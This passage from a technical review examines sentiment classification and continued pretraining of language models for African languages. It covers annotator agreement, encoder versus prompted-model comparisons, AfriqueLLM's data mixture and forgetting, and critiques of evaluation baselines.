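Here *P* is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, and *k* is the number of labels. Random labelling gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa ranged from 0.20 in Oromo to 0.66 in Hausa. If annotators had only three labels to choose from, 0.20 means that the two Oromo annotators agreed on 47% of tweets, compared with 33% by chance. With three annotators and few three-way splits, kappa roughly equals the share of tweets on which all three agreed, which is about two-thirds in Hausa and 43% in Kinyarwanda.

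Muhammad and colleagues trained the Oromo annotators but still found severe problems in the annotations. Annotators were hard to recruit and often lacked a computer or a reliable internet connection.

In other languages, the tweets themselves were hard to label. Without its tone marks, the Yoruba word *ede* can mean "language" or "crayfish". One Igbo sentence in the data is an insult as a question ("Will you ever talk sensibly?") but praise as a statement ("Sometimes you act with great maturity"), and many people leave out the question mark. In Twi, *tweaa* used to be an insult but is now often a joke. Mozambican tweets mixed in languages that some annotators didn't know.

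Sarcasm caused so much disagreement among annotators that the AfriSenti team excluded many Xitsonga and Mozambican Portuguese tweets. For Algerian Arabic, two more people labelled the disputed tweets, and the team discarded any that were still unresolved. The team also removed offensive Algerian tweets to protect the annotators. AfriSenti's tweets are therefore probably easier to classify than ordinary tweets, and scores on its Algerian tweets are weak evidence of how well a classifier handles offensive language.

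Agreement also depends on how researchers organise the work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. It was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Tweet length and labelling speed made almost no difference.

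Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time judge borderline cases similarly. The students were supposed to work independently, but they may also have sat together and compared answers, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. The most common disagreement by far was between negative and neutral, partly because political comments in Setswana are often indirect.

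### What African-language text adds

Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned seven encoders on each of the 12 languages with training data and averaged the scores over five runs. They label the scores as accuracy in the caption of their results table but as F1 in the text. The scores are probably weighted F1, because *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) lists the same scores for AfroXLMR-large as weighted F1.

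*SemEval-2023 Task 12* describes a public competition on the AfriSenti data, which 44 teams entered. The winning team, NLNDE, started from AfroXLMR-large and continued its pretraining separately for each language, using news, Wikipedia and other web text and then the AfriSenti training tweets without their labels. Only then did the team fine-tune it on the labelled tweets. The table shows its scores next to those of two unmodified encoders:

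| Language | Training tweets | Kappa | XLM-R large | AfroXLMR-large | NLNDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 14,173 | 0.66 | 75.7 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 0.61 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Yoruba | 8,523 | 0.65 | 62.4 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 0.47 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,584 | 0.62 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 64.8 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5,122 | 0.60 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 71.9 |
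| Twi | 3,482 | 0.51 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 0.43 | 55.7 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 3,064 | 0.50 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Swahili | 1,811 | not given | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,652 | 0.41 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Xitsonga | 805 | 0.50 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 60.7 |
| Average | | | 63.1 | 67.2 | 71.3 |

Adapting XLM-R to African languages raised the average by 4.1 points, but more than half of that gain came from Kinyarwanda and Yoruba, which were not in the model's original pretraining text. The gain averaged 2.3 points in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, which were already in that text.

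NLNDE's extra pretraining added another 4.1 points on average. The largest increase, 13 points in Xitsonga, is the least certain, because the Xitsonga test has only 255 tweets, which gives each score a margin of error of about 6 points. The runner-up, PALI, came within about a point of the winner by combining the predictions of several existing models, including some fine-tuned on AfriSenti tweets translated into English. A team without the resources for more pretraining can therefore get most of the same benefit in other ways.

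The smaller encoders make it easier to separate the effects of language, size and source of text. The table shows the average change in score from XLM-R base, calculated from Muhammad and colleagues' results. The middle column covers the seven languages that have training tweets and were in the pretraining data of both AfriBERTa and AfroXLMR: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili and Yoruba. The last column covers Twi, Xitsonga, Mozambican Portuguese and the two Arabic dialects.

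| Model and how it differs from XLM-R base | Seven African languages | Twi, Xitsonga, Portuguese, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa large: pretrained only on African languages | +3.4 | −5.8 |
| AfroXLMR-base: adapted to African languages | +3.4 | −0.5 |
| XLM-T: adapted to tweets in many languages | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| mDeBERTaV3: a newer general multilingual encoder | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| XLM-R large: twice the parameters | +1.5 | +0.2 |
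| AfroXLMR-large: twice the parameters, adapted to African languages | +6.9 | +2.5 |

AfriBERTa has less than half the parameters of AfroXLMR-base but gained as much in the languages it was pretrained on. Its losses in other languages came from Portuguese and the Arabic dialects, where it trailed XLM-R base by 12 points on average. XLM-R was pretrained on large amounts of standard Arabic and Portuguese text, while AfriBERTa had no text in either language. AfriBERTa led XLM-R base by about 4 points in Twi and Xitsonga, which were in neither model's pretraining data. This may be because its corpus includes related languages, such as Kinyarwanda and Swahili for Xitsonga.

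Doubling XLM-R's size added 1.5 points in the seven African languages, and adapting the smaller model to those languages added 3.4. Doing both added 6.9, more than the two gains combined. Extra parameters seem to be more useful once a model has enough text in a language to train them.

The result for mDeBERTaV3 slightly weakens the case for African-language pretraining. Its developers pretrained it on about the same hundred languages as XLM-R, but with a different design and training method. It gained 2.9 points in the seven African languages, nearly as much as AfroXLMR-base, without any special attention to those languages. XLM-R base is therefore a somewhat weak baseline, and part of a reported gain over it might disappear against a better general model. Developers could presumably adapt mDeBERTaV3 to African languages too, but these results don't show how much that would add.

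#### One shared model or a copy per language

Alabi and colleagues also tested their adapted models on tweets. They used NaijaSenti, an earlier collection in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin that AfriSenti later absorbed, together with one set of Amharic tweets and one of English:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Pidgin | Yoruba | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 51.4 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
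| With MAFT (AfroXLMR-base) | 53.0 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| With LAFT, one copy per language | 55.0 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 73.1 |

The shared model gained 1.6 points on average in the five African languages, almost as much as the separate copies, which gained 2.0. The two were also close on names and news topics. The Pidgin copy did worse than the original model, probably because so little Pidgin text was available.

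The shared model gained 1.6 points in sentiment classification, about half of what the same adaptation added in recognising names (2.8) and classifying news topics (4.0). Alabi and colleagues adapted their models on news and web text, which is much more like the text in the name and topic tests than the tweets in the sentiment test.

### What text from Twitter adds

Comparing XLM-T with AfroXLMR-base is the best check on how much the source of the text matters. XLM-T is XLM-R base with further pretraining on 198 million tweets, not selected by language. It gained 1.2 points in the seven African languages, compared with 3.4 for AfroXLMR-base, so African news and web text helped more in these languages than tweets mostly in other languages.

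XLM-T did much better in the other languages, but the reason is less clear. Portuguese and Arabic were among the four most common languages in its tweets, so its gains in Portuguese and the Arabic dialects may come from training on more text in those languages as well as on more tweets. Xitsonga and Twi can't have made up much of the collection, yet scores in them rose by 6.4 and 3.7 points. This suggests that a model can learn something about how people write on Twitter that carries over between languages, though the Xitsonga figure again rests on 255 tweets.

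In *UIO at SemEval-2023 Task 12*, Rønningstad (2023) found that XLM-T scored 68.9 on AfriSenti tweets, while a version of AfroXLMR scored 65.2. However, XLM-T had more than twice as many parameters, so the comparison favoured it. A copy of XLM-T already trained to classify sentiment in eight languages did no better on average (68.6).

Rønningstad also tried fine-tuning on all 12 languages together, which lowered the average by about 3 points compared with using only tweets in the test language. Labelled Hausa tweets can help with a language that has none of its own. In AfriSenti, an AfroXLMR-large classifier trained only on Hausa scored 47.1 in Oromo and 68.6 in Tigrinya, higher than one trained on all 12 languages. But once a language has a thousand or more labelled tweets, adding other languages seems to hurt performance overall.

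#### Formal Hausa

If the source of the text matters, additional Hausa text should help less when it is formal. In *Investigating the Impact of Language-Adaptive Fine-Tuning on Sentiment Analysis in Hausa Language*, Sani, Muhammad and Jarvis (2025) continued pretraining the small version of AfriBERTa on about 44,000 Hausa sentences from blogs, novels and scanned classics, then fine-tuned it on labelled Hausa tweets.

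With extra Hausa text, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on the tweets used to tune the model and stayed at 75% on the test tweets. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the experiment showed no real gain. Switching to the large version of AfriBERTa without the extra text raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.79.

Sani and colleagues blame the formal style of their corpus, and one of their examples shows why style matters. People say *Allah ya isa*, roughly "God will be the judge", to someone they will not forgive. A model trained on text where the phrase was mainly religious might well treat it as pious. But the corpus was also very small, and AfriBERTa had already been trained on far more Hausa, so the experiment can't show whether style or size mattered more.

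#### AfroXLMR-Social

For *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) collected African-language text closer to the kind that sentiment classifiers are used on. Their corpus has 3.56 million sentences in 14 languages, about half from X (formerly Twitter) and half from news sites. After removing any text that also appeared in the test data, they continued AfroXLMR's pretraining on this corpus.

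The average macro-F1 on AfriSenti rose from 51.4 to 58.2. These scores are lower than the weighted ones above because macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The difference is greatest in Nigerian Pidgin, where only 93 of 6,402 tweets are neutral (Aryal, Prioleau and Aryal, 2023, *Sentiment Analysis Across Multiple African Languages*). A classifier that scores an F1 of 75 on both positive and negative tweets but never identifies a neutral one would have a weighted F1 of 74 there and a macro-F1 of 50. AfroXLMR's macro-F1 in Pidgin was 50.5.

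The gains did not increase with the amount of new text. Hausa gained 2.3 points from 672,000 sentences, while Twi gained 8.8 from fewer than 9,000. The model was already good at Hausa, which left less room for improvement. Algerian Arabic gained 12.4 points with no Algerian text in the corpus, perhaps because the corpus has some Moroccan Arabic.

Belay and colleagues also tried continuing AfroXLMR's pretraining on much less data, about 71,000 texts that other researchers had collected for classifying emotions, without the labels. Excluding Swahili, whose starting score was abnormally low, this raised the average on AfriSenti by 2.3 points, compared with 4.9 from the whole corpus on the same languages. A small collection of relevant posts therefore gave nearly half the benefit of a corpus about 50 times its size.

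### Baselines that did not learn the task

Several reported gains are large mainly because the comparison model failed to train. In Belay and colleagues' results, AfroXLMR's macro-F1 in Swahili was 28.3 before the extra pretraining and 61.4 after it. About 59% of the Swahili tweets are neutral, so labeling every tweet neutral would give a macro-F1 of about 25. The original AfroXLMR had probably learned to do little more than that, although the same model got a weighted F1 of 60.8 in Muhammad and colleagues' tests. Without Swahili, the average gain from pretraining on social media and news text falls from 6.8 points to 4.8.

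Aryal and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on tweets in 12 languages at once. AfroXLMR had a weighted F1 of 0.67, AfriBERTa 0.66 and XLM-R 0.19, which they take as evidence that general models don't suit African languages. But 36% of the tweets are neutral, so a program that labelled every tweet neutral would have an accuracy of 0.36, a precision of 0.13 and a weighted F1 of 0.19, the same scores they report for XLM-R.

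Muhammad and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, and AfriBERTa scored 64.7 to XLM-R base's 64.3. AfriBERTa's lead was 0.4 points, compared with 47 in the other study. AfroXLMR-base scored 68.4, a modest advantage of about 4 points over both.

Abdulmumin and colleagues report that fine-tuning on their Setswana tweets improved encoders by 29 to 43 points over a baseline with no sentiment training. To measure the baseline, the researchers put each tweet into a template with a blank and checked which sentiment word the encoder gave the highest probability. The baseline scores ranged from 8.7 to 20.6, below random guessing. The result shows that labelled tweets are necessary, but not that any of the encoders models Setswana well.

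Scores on AfriSenti's development tweets, which teams used to tune their systems before the organisers released the test, can also be misleading. In Moroccan Arabic, Rønningstad's classifier scored 97.5% on them, while the best score in the competition was 64.8%. Many of the development tweets were probably identical or very similar to training tweets. Aryal and colleagues tested on the development tweets, which may be why their Moroccan score (0.77) is so much higher than Muhammad and colleagues' scores for the same kinds of model.

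### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

Developers can also skip fine-tuning and prompt a large generative model. Belay and colleagues compared AfroXLMR-Social with results that Ojo and colleagues had published in *AfroBench* for prompted models. They used AfriSenti and AfriHate, a collection in 15 African languages whose texts are labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. These are average macro-F1 scores:

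| Model | AfriSenti | AfriHate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| AfroXLMR-Social, fine-tuned | 57.7 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o appears clearly worse than AfroXLMR-Social at detecting hate speech. It appears clearly better at sentiment because the average includes Oromo and Tigrinya, which have no training tweets, and AfroXLMR-Social scored only about 24 in each. Over the 12 languages with training tweets, AfroXLMR-Social averages 63.8, about the same as GPT-4o's 62.6 over all 14. GPT-4o's advantage in sentiment is that it needs no labelled tweets, which matters most in languages that have none.

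On AfriHate, the lead over GPT-4o comes more from labelled examples than from the extra pretraining. AfroXLMR was already ahead of GPT-4o without the social media text, averaging 65.2 or 67.0 depending on which of Belay and colleagues' tables one uses. Thousands of labelled examples can train a model to separate the categories as the annotators did, while a model given only a prompt has to infer those distinctions.

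The same thing may explain the large gap between fine-tuned and prompted models in Hausa. In *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues had one trained annotator per language label about 1,500 to 1,900 posts in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. On the Hausa posts, a fine-tuned AfroXLMR-Social had a weighted F1 of 92.9, while no prompted model scored above 66.7. With a single annotator, a fine-tuned model can learn that person's labelling habits as well as the language, so its score probably overstates how often other Hausa speakers would agree with it.

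#### Newer models in Setswana

AfroBench's models date from 2024. On the Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-5 and Gemini 3:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa, fine-tuned | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| AfroXLMR-base, fine-tuned | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3, no examples | 57.1 | 57.4 |
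| Gemini 3, a few examples | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5, a few examples | 62.2 | 62.5 |

GPT-5 beat the best encoder by 8.6 points of macro-F1 with only a few labelled tweets in its prompt, while the encoders were trained on about 2,800. Its accuracy was 5.8 points higher, a difference of about 20 tweets in a test set of roughly 350, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. The labelled examples raised GPT-5's score by more than 5 points but did not improve Gemini 3's, so GPT-5's lead may partly reflect how well it uses examples rather than how well it handles Setswana.

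This comparison is also unfair to language-specific pretraining, because none of the three encoders was pretrained on any Setswana. AfroXLMR-base was pretrained on Sesotho, a close relative, which may be why it did best. The researchers did not test PuoBERTa, the Setswana-only encoder, or continue AfroXLMR's pretraining on Setswana text the way NLNDE did for each of its languages. A 4-point gain, NLNDE's average, would close about half of the 8.6-point difference.

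Prompting GPT-5 costs more per tweet than running a small encoder. For a few hundred customer complaints in Setswana, GPT-5 would probably still be the better choice, because labelling thousands of tweets to train an encoder would cost far more than the prompts. An encoder is attractive for classifying millions of posts a month, or for a company that can't send its customers' messages to an outside provider.

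### Has the gap with English narrowed?

Scores from separate tweet collections can't show how far language-specific pretraining closes the gap between languages. In Alabi and colleagues' tests, XLM-R base scored 78.4 on Hausa tweets and 66.2 on English ones. Subtracting the Hausa score from the English score gives a gap of −12.2 points, which would mean that the model serves Hausa speakers better than English speakers, even though it learned from vastly more English. After the model was adapted to African languages, the gap was −15.1 points.

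The gap with English depends heavily on which English test is used. Muhammad and colleagues note that classifiers reach 97.5% accuracy on some English texts, such as film reviews. AfroXLMR-large scores 80.7 on Hausa tweets, about 17 points lower. But film reviews are longer and clearer than tweets, and the English ones often have only two possible labels.

The *SAINT* results are an even plainer warning. All these scores are weighted F1, and each fine-tuned model learned from posts in the test language only:

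| Model | Hausa | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained on English, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 66.8 |
| XLM-R base, fine-tuned | 87.4 | 64.7 |
| AfroXLMR-Social, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, three examples | 66.4 | 72.7 |

An encoder that had learned only English scored 22 points higher on Hausa than on English. It can't have known much Hausa, so the Hausa labels must have been easy to predict from a few words or from an uneven mix of classes. The English posts were mostly about vaccines, where opinions may be harder to classify, while the Hausa comments covered politics, religion and culture. (The published table may swap English and German in places, but the encoders scored far lower on both than on Hausa.)

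For the encoders, Hausa appears to be the easier language, and for GPT-4o mini it is English.

Scores for the same language can differ between studies by more than the gain from pretraining. XLM-R base scored 76.9 on Yoruba tweets from NaijaSenti in Alabi and colleagues' study, but 62.7 on those from AfriSenti in Muhammad and colleagues', although AfriSenti took its Yoruba tweets from NaijaSenti. This 14-point difference is larger than the 12 points that adaptation added to XLM-R large in Yoruba. The studies trained their classifiers differently and may have split the tweets or calculated the scores differently.

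#### What can be inferred without parallel data

The size of the gap is unknown, but Alabi and colleagues' tests allow an estimate of how much adaptation changed it. The shared model raised the average score in the five African languages by 1.6 points and lowered the English score by 0.6. If a point means about the same on each test, the gap between English and these languages shrank by 2.2 points for users of that model. But English speakers can keep using the original XLM-R or switch to a better English model, so the services available to the two groups moved closer by 1.6 points at most. That could be anything from a small fraction of the gap to nearly all of it.

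A parallel test would settle this. NollySenti, a collection of Nigerian film reviews, includes English reviews that translators put into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, so researchers can compare the same opinions in each language. None of the results above comes from it. Translated film reviews contain little of the slang and language mixing that make tweets hard to classify, so a model could have a small gap on NollySenti and a much larger one on Twitter. The translation may also weaken or change the sentiment.

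Agreement between annotators is a rougher substitute that works with the existing tweets. In Hausa, all three annotators agreed on about 66% of tweets. On most of the rest, two of the three chose the winning label, so the average annotator matched the final label about 0.66 + (2/3 × 0.34) = 89% of the time. This is roughly the best score to expect from a classifier, though it is probably a little too high because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label.

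The winning system's scores fall short of this limit by about 4 points in Igbo, 6 in Hausa, 8 in Yoruba and Kinyarwanda, 15 in Nigerian Pidgin, and 22 or 23 in Moroccan Arabic and Xitsonga. In Setswana, where the annotators had five labels, the same calculation gives a limit of about 90%, and GPT-5's accuracy was 62.5%. These figures compare weighted F1 with accuracy and assume that few tweets split the annotators three ways, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences between languages are harder to dismiss. The Xitsonga and Setswana classifiers are far below their limits. A Hausa classifier may be close to the point where the labels themselves limit its score, and this test would then show little gain from more pretraining.

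## Adapting large generative models to African languages

An encoder such as AfroXLMR can label tweets, but it can't translate a leaflet or answer a question in Hausa. Developers who want an open model for those jobs usually take a large generative model and train it further on African text, as researchers did with XLM-R to make AfroXLMR. This step, called continued pretraining, has added more than 20 points to the scores of generative models that had seen little African text, but much less to those that already handled some African languages. The best adapted models are still well behind proprietary ones.

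### How continued pretraining works

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, adapted models from Meta (Llama 3.1), Google (Gemma 3) and Alibaba (Qwen 3) to 20 African languages. They followed the same steps for each one:

1. They started from the published parameters of the general model, in the version that its developer had not yet taught to follow instructions.
2. They packed the new text into sequences of about 16,000 tokens.
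3. The model predicted each token from only the ones before it, with the same kind of penalty for wrong guesses as in encoder pretraining.
4. After every batch of about 4 million tokens, the training algorithm adjusted all the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.
5. They stopped after one pass through the mixture. This took about 6,000 batches for Gemma and 7,400 for Llama, whose tokenizer evidently splits the same text into more pieces.

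The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, took 31 hours on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, affects both how much the model learns and how much it forgets. In trials on the smallest Gemma model, the lowest rate gave a translation score of 46.4 and a general knowledge score of 36.4. A rate 50 times higher raised translation to 61.1 and lowered knowledge to 34.7. At 200 times the lowest rate, knowledge fell to 27.5, close to the 25 expected from guessing. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because training on new text changes the same parameters that held the model's earlier abilities. Yu and colleagues chose the middle rate.

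#### Sharing out the text with UniMax

The 20 languages have very different amounts of text. Yu and colleagues found 5.30 billion tokens of Afrikaans and 92 million of Tswana, a ratio of 58 to 1. To even this out they used UniMax, a rule that gives each language as equal a share as possible without repeating any text too often:

$$t_l = \min(c,\; 4\,r_l)$$

Here *r*<sub>l</sub> is the number of tokens available in language *l*, *t*<sub>l</sub> is the number used in training, and *c* is a cap that applies to every language. (The paper describes the limit as five passes, but its token counts for these languages work out at four.)

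The cap on each language depends on the total budget. An equal split of 22.8 billion tokens among 24 languages (the 20 African ones plus English, French, Portuguese and Arabic) would give each 950 million. Eight languages have too little text to fill their share even when it is used four times, so UniMax divides the unused tokens among the other 16, which get 1.07 billion each. For Afrikaans, that is only a fifth of the available text. Tswana has 92 million tokens, so using them four times gives 368 million. The ratio of Afrikaans to Tswana tokens therefore drops from 58 to about 3.

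UniMax balances text by its language label, so it cannot correct for mislabeled text. All of the Moroccan Arabic came from FineWeb2, where native speakers found that only about 4% of a sample labeled as Moroccan Arabic was really in that language. If that sample is typical, only about 44 million of the model's 1.07 billion "Moroccan Arabic" tokens are genuine, half as many as Tswana had before any repetition.

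#### Code, mathematics and translated text

The researchers added three other kinds of text because web pages in African languages cover few subjects:

| Part of the mixture | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Text in 20 African languages | 18.5 billion |
| English, French, Portuguese and Arabic | 4.3 billion |
| Educational mathematics, in English | 1.1 billion |
| Python code | 1.0 billion |
| English documents and maths solutions, machine-translated | 0.3 billion |
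| Total | 25.2 billion |

The four high-resource languages are included as rehearsal data to limit forgetting. For the translated part, GPT-4.1 translated English documents on ten subjects, such as health, history and politics, along with worked solutions to mathematics problems, into 17 of the 20 languages, leaving out the Arabic dialects.

### Which ingredients matter

To test the mixture, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B several times with different ingredients. These are average scores in the African languages covered by the training:

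| Model | Translation | Maths | Knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Plus code, maths and translated documents | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Plus code, maths and sentence pairs | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Google's instruction-following version, not adapted | 47.8 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 40.2 |

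Web text alone improved translation scores by 13 points and slightly lowered maths and knowledge scores. The other ingredients brought knowledge scores back to their starting level and raised maths scores by 7 points.

Yu and colleagues credit the translated documents as well as the code and mathematics, but the evidence for the translated documents is weaker. They tested code and mathematics alone only on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, where the maths score rose from 10.7 to 14.7. Adding translated documents raised it only to 14.8. On the larger model, translated documents did better than sentence pairs from NLLB, Meta's translation project, but the study reports no result for that model without either.

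The last row of the table shows that Google's free instruction-following version scored higher in maths than every adapted version, which is a problem for anyone who wants an adapted model as a maths tutor. It scored higher because further training after pretraining can also teach problem-solving, and Yu and colleagues did not give their models this training. They name the shortage of good instruction data in African languages as an obstacle to using the models.

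### Large gains from a low start

Yu and colleagues tested their models on AfroBench-Lite, the seven-task benchmark described earlier, in all the African languages each task covers. In the table below, the African columns average seven tasks over the 20 training languages, while the English columns average five tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Model | African, before | African, after | English, before | English, after |
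|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, not adapted | 60.7 | | | |

Qwen 3 officially supports very few African languages, so it started low and gained the most from adaptation. Before adaptation, the 14B model solved 88% of the maths problems in English but 17% in the African languages, because it often could not understand the questions. Gemma 3 12B already handled many of the languages and gained only 4 points, about three-quarters of them from translation. Its average on the other six tasks rose from 56.6 to 57.8.

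Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than the languages it already covers. Their comparison of small models supports this: Gemma 3 4B scored higher than Qwen 3 4B in African languages before adaptation (40.3 to 31.5) but lower afterward (47.9 to 54.9). Language coverage also helps, since Qwen 3.5 4B, a successor that supports more languages, reached 57.1 with the same training mixture.

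After adaptation, Qwen 3 14B beat Gemma 3 27B, a model nearly twice its size, by 2.9 points. Qwen led by 15 points in translation and 10 in maths, while Gemma was better at general knowledge and at classifying topics and intents. Excluding translation, Qwen's lead shrinks to 0.8 points, so a developer who doesn't need translation could get about the same quality from the larger model without training anything.

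The paper gives three different figures for how much Qwen 3 14B gained. The gain is 23.3 points in the table of all seven tasks and 26.6 in a table restricted to 11 languages. The text gives 10.6, referring to a chart that leaves out translation, but the gain without translation in the seven-task table is 20.5, so 10.6 is probably a misprint. The paper also concludes that the adapted Qwen model translates better than the largest NLLB model, but in its tables Qwen scores 63.8 and NLLB 65.7. The adapted Gemma 3 12B is about level with NLLB, scoring 66.2 in one table and 65.0 in another.

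Adaptation also improved the translation of longer texts. On health documents translated from English into five African languages, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.9 out of 100, and the adapted version scored 58.5. A copy of Llama that other researchers had trained on about 4,000 translated health documents scored 47.8.

Adaptation helped most in the languages where the base model performed worst. Gemma 3 12B gained 13.1 points in Oromo and 11.0 in Yoruba, but 0.9 in Amharic, and it lost 0.5 points in Swahili.

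### Forgetting English, and the gap that remains

English scores fell in four of the five models in the table. The relative loss was 4% for Qwen 3 14B, 7% for Gemma 3 12B and 11% for Llama, even though the adaptation data for each model included over a billion tokens of English. Llama's English maths held up, but its accuracy at identifying the topic of an English sentence dropped from 81% to 66%.

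A fall in English makes the language gap look smaller, so it matters for the share of the gap closed. In maths, where the problems are the same in every language, Qwen 3 14B went from 88.0 to 82.2 in English and from 16.6 to 45.0 in the African languages. The gap shrank from 71.4 points to 37.2, which closes

$$1 - \frac{37.2}{71.4} = 48\%$$

English speakers, though, can keep using the original model. Measured against its English score of 88.0, the remaining gap is 43.0 points and the share closed is 40%. The table repeats the calculation for the other tasks whose items are translations of one another:

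| Task | English | African languages | Share of gap closed | Share closed if English users keep the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.0 to 82.2 | 16.6 to 45.0 | 48% | 40% |
| Knowledge | 82.4 to 80.7 | 39.7 to 52.2 | 33% | 29% |
| Inference | 66.1 to 60.6 | 43.2 to 49.0 | 49% | 25% |
| Reading | 94.6 to 93.4 | 50.7 to 74.6 | 57% | 55% |
| Topic | 85.7 to 82.6 | 66.3 to 82.6 | 100% | 84% |

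These are large shares, but the starting model hardly covered African languages. A Yoruba speaker who already used Gemma 3 27B would notice much less improvement.

The measure can be badly misleading, as Gemma 3 12B's results show. Adaptation lowered the model's topic classification score from 83.2 to 73.6 in English and from 79.2 to 75.1 on average across the African languages. By the formula, this closed more than the whole gap, even though both scores fell.

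Forgetting also affects the people the adaptation is meant to help, because many of them write in English or French as well, sometimes in the same message. French scores fell by 3% to 9% in every model.

### Languages outside the training text

AfroBench-Lite includes five languages that were not among the original 20: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Adapting Qwen 3.5 4B to the 20 languages did not improve its average score on these five, which was 32.3 before and 32.0 after. Yu and colleagues then added text in 30 more languages, including these five, and the average on the five rose to 48.6. Scores on the original 20 languages did not fall.

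The model improved with little text. The collection has 42 million tokens of Luganda, 24 million of Lingala and 11 million of Twi (plus another 11 million labelled Akan), and training went through all of it five times. In Ewe, which has 18 million tokens, the model went from solving 6% of maths problems to 21%, and its topic classification score rose from 43% to 75%. The benchmark doesn't cover the other 25 added languages, so nobody knows whether they improved as much.

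Luganda was an exception to the lack of transfer. When the researchers adapted Qwen 3 14B to the 20 languages alone, its accuracy at recognising intents in Luganda rose from 32% to 58%, although the mixture contained no Luganda. The mixture did include Kinyarwanda, a fairly close relative. Accuracy in Wolof, which has no such relative in the mixture, fell from 33% to 31%.

Yu and colleagues left Umbundu, Tumbuka, Nuer and Chokwe out of even the larger version. Umbundu is one of the most widely spoken languages of Angola, but the collections contain only 541,000 tokens of it.

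### Why one model scored both 21 and 46

Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) made Lugha-Llama, an earlier adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B, by continuing the model's pretraining on 10 billion tokens, mostly in 16 African languages, for 355 hours of H100 time. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues give it an African average of 21.0 on AfroBench-Lite, whereas Yu and colleagues give it 45.9 on the same seven tasks.

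Some of this difference comes from the languages tested. The readiness report covers 14, including Lingala, Luganda and Wolof, which Lugha-Llama never trained on, while Yu and colleagues average over the 20 languages in their own training text. The two studies also use different translation scores. One measures how many strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, and the other comes from a program trained to predict human ratings.

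Yu and colleagues publish scores for each language under both translation measures. Averaging their scores over the readiness report's 14 languages, using its translation measure, gives about 40. The choice of languages and translation measure therefore explains about 6 of the 25 points.

The other 19 points must come mostly from how each team ran the test. Lugha-Llama's English reading scores are further evidence of this, at 22% in the readiness report and 85% in Yu and colleagues' test. The questions have four choices, so 22% is worse than guessing, and a lack of African text can't explain that result in English. Yu and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, or eight for maths. The readiness report's figures look like those of a model given no examples of the kind of answer wanted, which is a serious handicap for a model not trained to follow instructions.

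An adapted Qwen 3 14B had the same trouble in *AfrIFact*, Azime and colleagues' fact-checking test. This is the model mentioned earlier that went from 34% to 77% when given three examples. Light fine-tuning on about 2,300 labelled claims also helped, raising its average on the health claims in African languages from 34% to 60%.

When prompted with examples, Lugha-Llama scored only slightly higher than Llama on the harder tasks. It averaged 33.2 to Llama's 30.0 on knowledge questions, where guessing gives 25, and 5.1 to 4.5 in maths. The gain was larger on questions that need an answer of a few words, where it averaged 34.2 to Llama's 20.1.

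### Training on translated text

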